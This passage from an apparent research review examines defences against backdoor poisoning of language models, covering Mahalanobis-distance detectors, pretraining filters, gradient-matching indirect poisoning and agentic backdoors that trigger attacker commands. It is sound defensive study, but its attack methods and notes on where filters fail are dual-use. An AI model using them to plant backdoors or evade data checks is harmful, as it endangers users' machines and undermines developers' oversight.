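However, this test was almost impossible for an outlier detector because every sample in these datasets was poisoned, which left no clean majority for the poison to differ from. The result doesn't show that the same detectors would miss a small group of poisons with a conventional trigger. A much simpler filter, which looks for words that are unusually common compared with a reference dataset, caught every poison in an ordinary backdoor dataset with a rare word as the trigger, but no more than 5.4% of the Phantom Transfer samples.

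#### Mahalanobis distance

The best evidence on Mahalanobis distance comes from Hu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DUP*. They assumed a user has a backdoored model and some clean samples, and wants to recognise triggered inputs at test time. Their score is the mean or maximum Mahalanobis distance from the clean samples across three layers of the network, plus a measure of how the features change between layers.

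They compared it with DAN, a detector from *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) that uses distances from clean samples at every layer. The table gives AUCs as percentages for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

| Trigger | DAN | Mahalanobis, three layers | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 62.2 | 95.6 | 94.4 |
| Added sentence | 59.3 | 98.2 | 97.9 |
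| Biblical style | 77.8 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Sentence structure | 70.7 | 91.8 | 92.9 |

Mahalanobis distance accounted for nearly all of the full score's detection performance, which also depended heavily on the choice of layers. For the rare-word trigger, the full score had an AUC of 51.3% with the first half of the layers and 90.2% with the second half. This agrees with the image experiments in which a trigger stood out only in the features of a network, or a layer, that had learned to represent it. The result also suggests that a defender should take features from the later layers of a model trained on the suspect text rather than from a general sentence-embedding model.

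Applying this method to a chatbot's training set would involve several untested steps. Hu, Ding and colleagues used the film reviews' class labels to choose the three layers. They also poisoned 20% of the training data, which gives the model many chances to learn the trigger. Despite a high AUC, the full score accepted 32% of inputs with the rare word at the chosen threshold and rejected 7.6% of clean ones. At those rates, if 1% of the samples were poisoned, only about one in 12 flagged samples would be poisoned.

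Some earlier studies filtered training text with scores of this kind. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) used DAN, clustering and a form of spectral signatures as baselines on text-classification data with 20% poison. Those datasets had labels, so they are closer to the image experiments than to instruction data.

### Filtering pretraining data

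Pretraining datasets contain far more text than anyone can check, but developers already filter them for quality. These filters could remove poison even though they aren't designed to detect it. In simulations by Graf and colleagues, replacing a page's comments with planted ones reduced its chance of passing the filters by only about a quarter, from 7.2% to 5.5%. The comments averaged under 40 words, and the filters score whole pages, so a page with a good article can pass despite a bad comment.

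Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed poisons that read less naturally, such as repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived in meaningful form.

#### Poison that never mentions what it teaches

RFTC works only if the malicious output appears in the training data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor without it. They adapted data taggants, the image watermark described earlier, to text. They aimed to make a model give a secret response to a secret prompt, both made of random tokens (words or parts of words), without putting either sequence in the training data.

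They again used gradient matching, this time to find texts x whose gradients point in nearly the same direction as the secret's. They maximised

cos(∇L(secret), ∇L(x)),

where L(secret) is the model's loss on the secret response given the secret prompt, and L(x) is its loss on the text x. Tokens can't change gradually as pixels can, so the researchers optimised a set of probabilities for the token at each position and then sampled from them.

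The poisoned texts made up less than 0.005% of the pretraining tokens for models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters. As with taggants, the owner tests a model by counting matches among its most likely predictions. If the largest model hadn't been trained on the poisoned data, the probability of a result as strong as the one observed would be about 10⁻⁵⁵. The poisoning didn't noticeably change accuracy on standard tests.

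A search for the secret prompt or response would find nothing, but the poisoned texts were mostly strings of unrelated words. A standard quality classifier rated all of them as low quality, though the researchers didn't report how much clean text it would also reject.

They also measured perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. The poisoned samples had an average perplexity of 8.6 and a minimum of 6.2, and the researchers concluded that a perplexity filter would remove them easily. That conclusion is hard to judge without the figures for clean text. They didn't test an outlier score based on features.

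The experiment shows that indirect poisoning works, but not that it can get past ordinary data cleaning. Requiring the texts to read naturally would leave fewer texts to choose from and might weaken the effect.

#### Backdoors in agents

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues targeted agents, which are models that can act on a user's computer. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned, and then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared.

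The triggers tested were a rare string and ordinary text that might already be on the victim's machine. The table gives results for the more effective kind of poison, averaged over three training runs. In the middle columns, an attack counts as successful if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size | Ordinary text, 32 attempts | Rare string, 32 attempts | Ordinary text, one attempt |
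|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% | 50.9% |

Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command. Larger models were more vulnerable, though results varied widely between runs, from 24.4% to 83.5% across three runs of the middle-sized model with ordinary text. In a single run with the largest model, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts with only 0.0005% poison, or 2,500 documents.

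Hu, Hu and colleagues argue, without testing any filter, that filtering would be difficult because a small amount of poison is enough and the poisoned documents read like ordinary prose. Their documents cover 10,000 technical topics and 50 styles, which supports this argument because a sentence-embedding model would probably place each one among clean documents on the same topic. A k-distance computed from those embeddings could then miss the poison even without masking.

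However, the poisoned documents all had to contain the same command, which would appear in about 500,000 documents at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. A defender could look for rare strings that recur across unrelated topics, but legitimate installation commands also recur on many web pages, and nobody has measured how many false alarms such a search would raise. Hu, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run.
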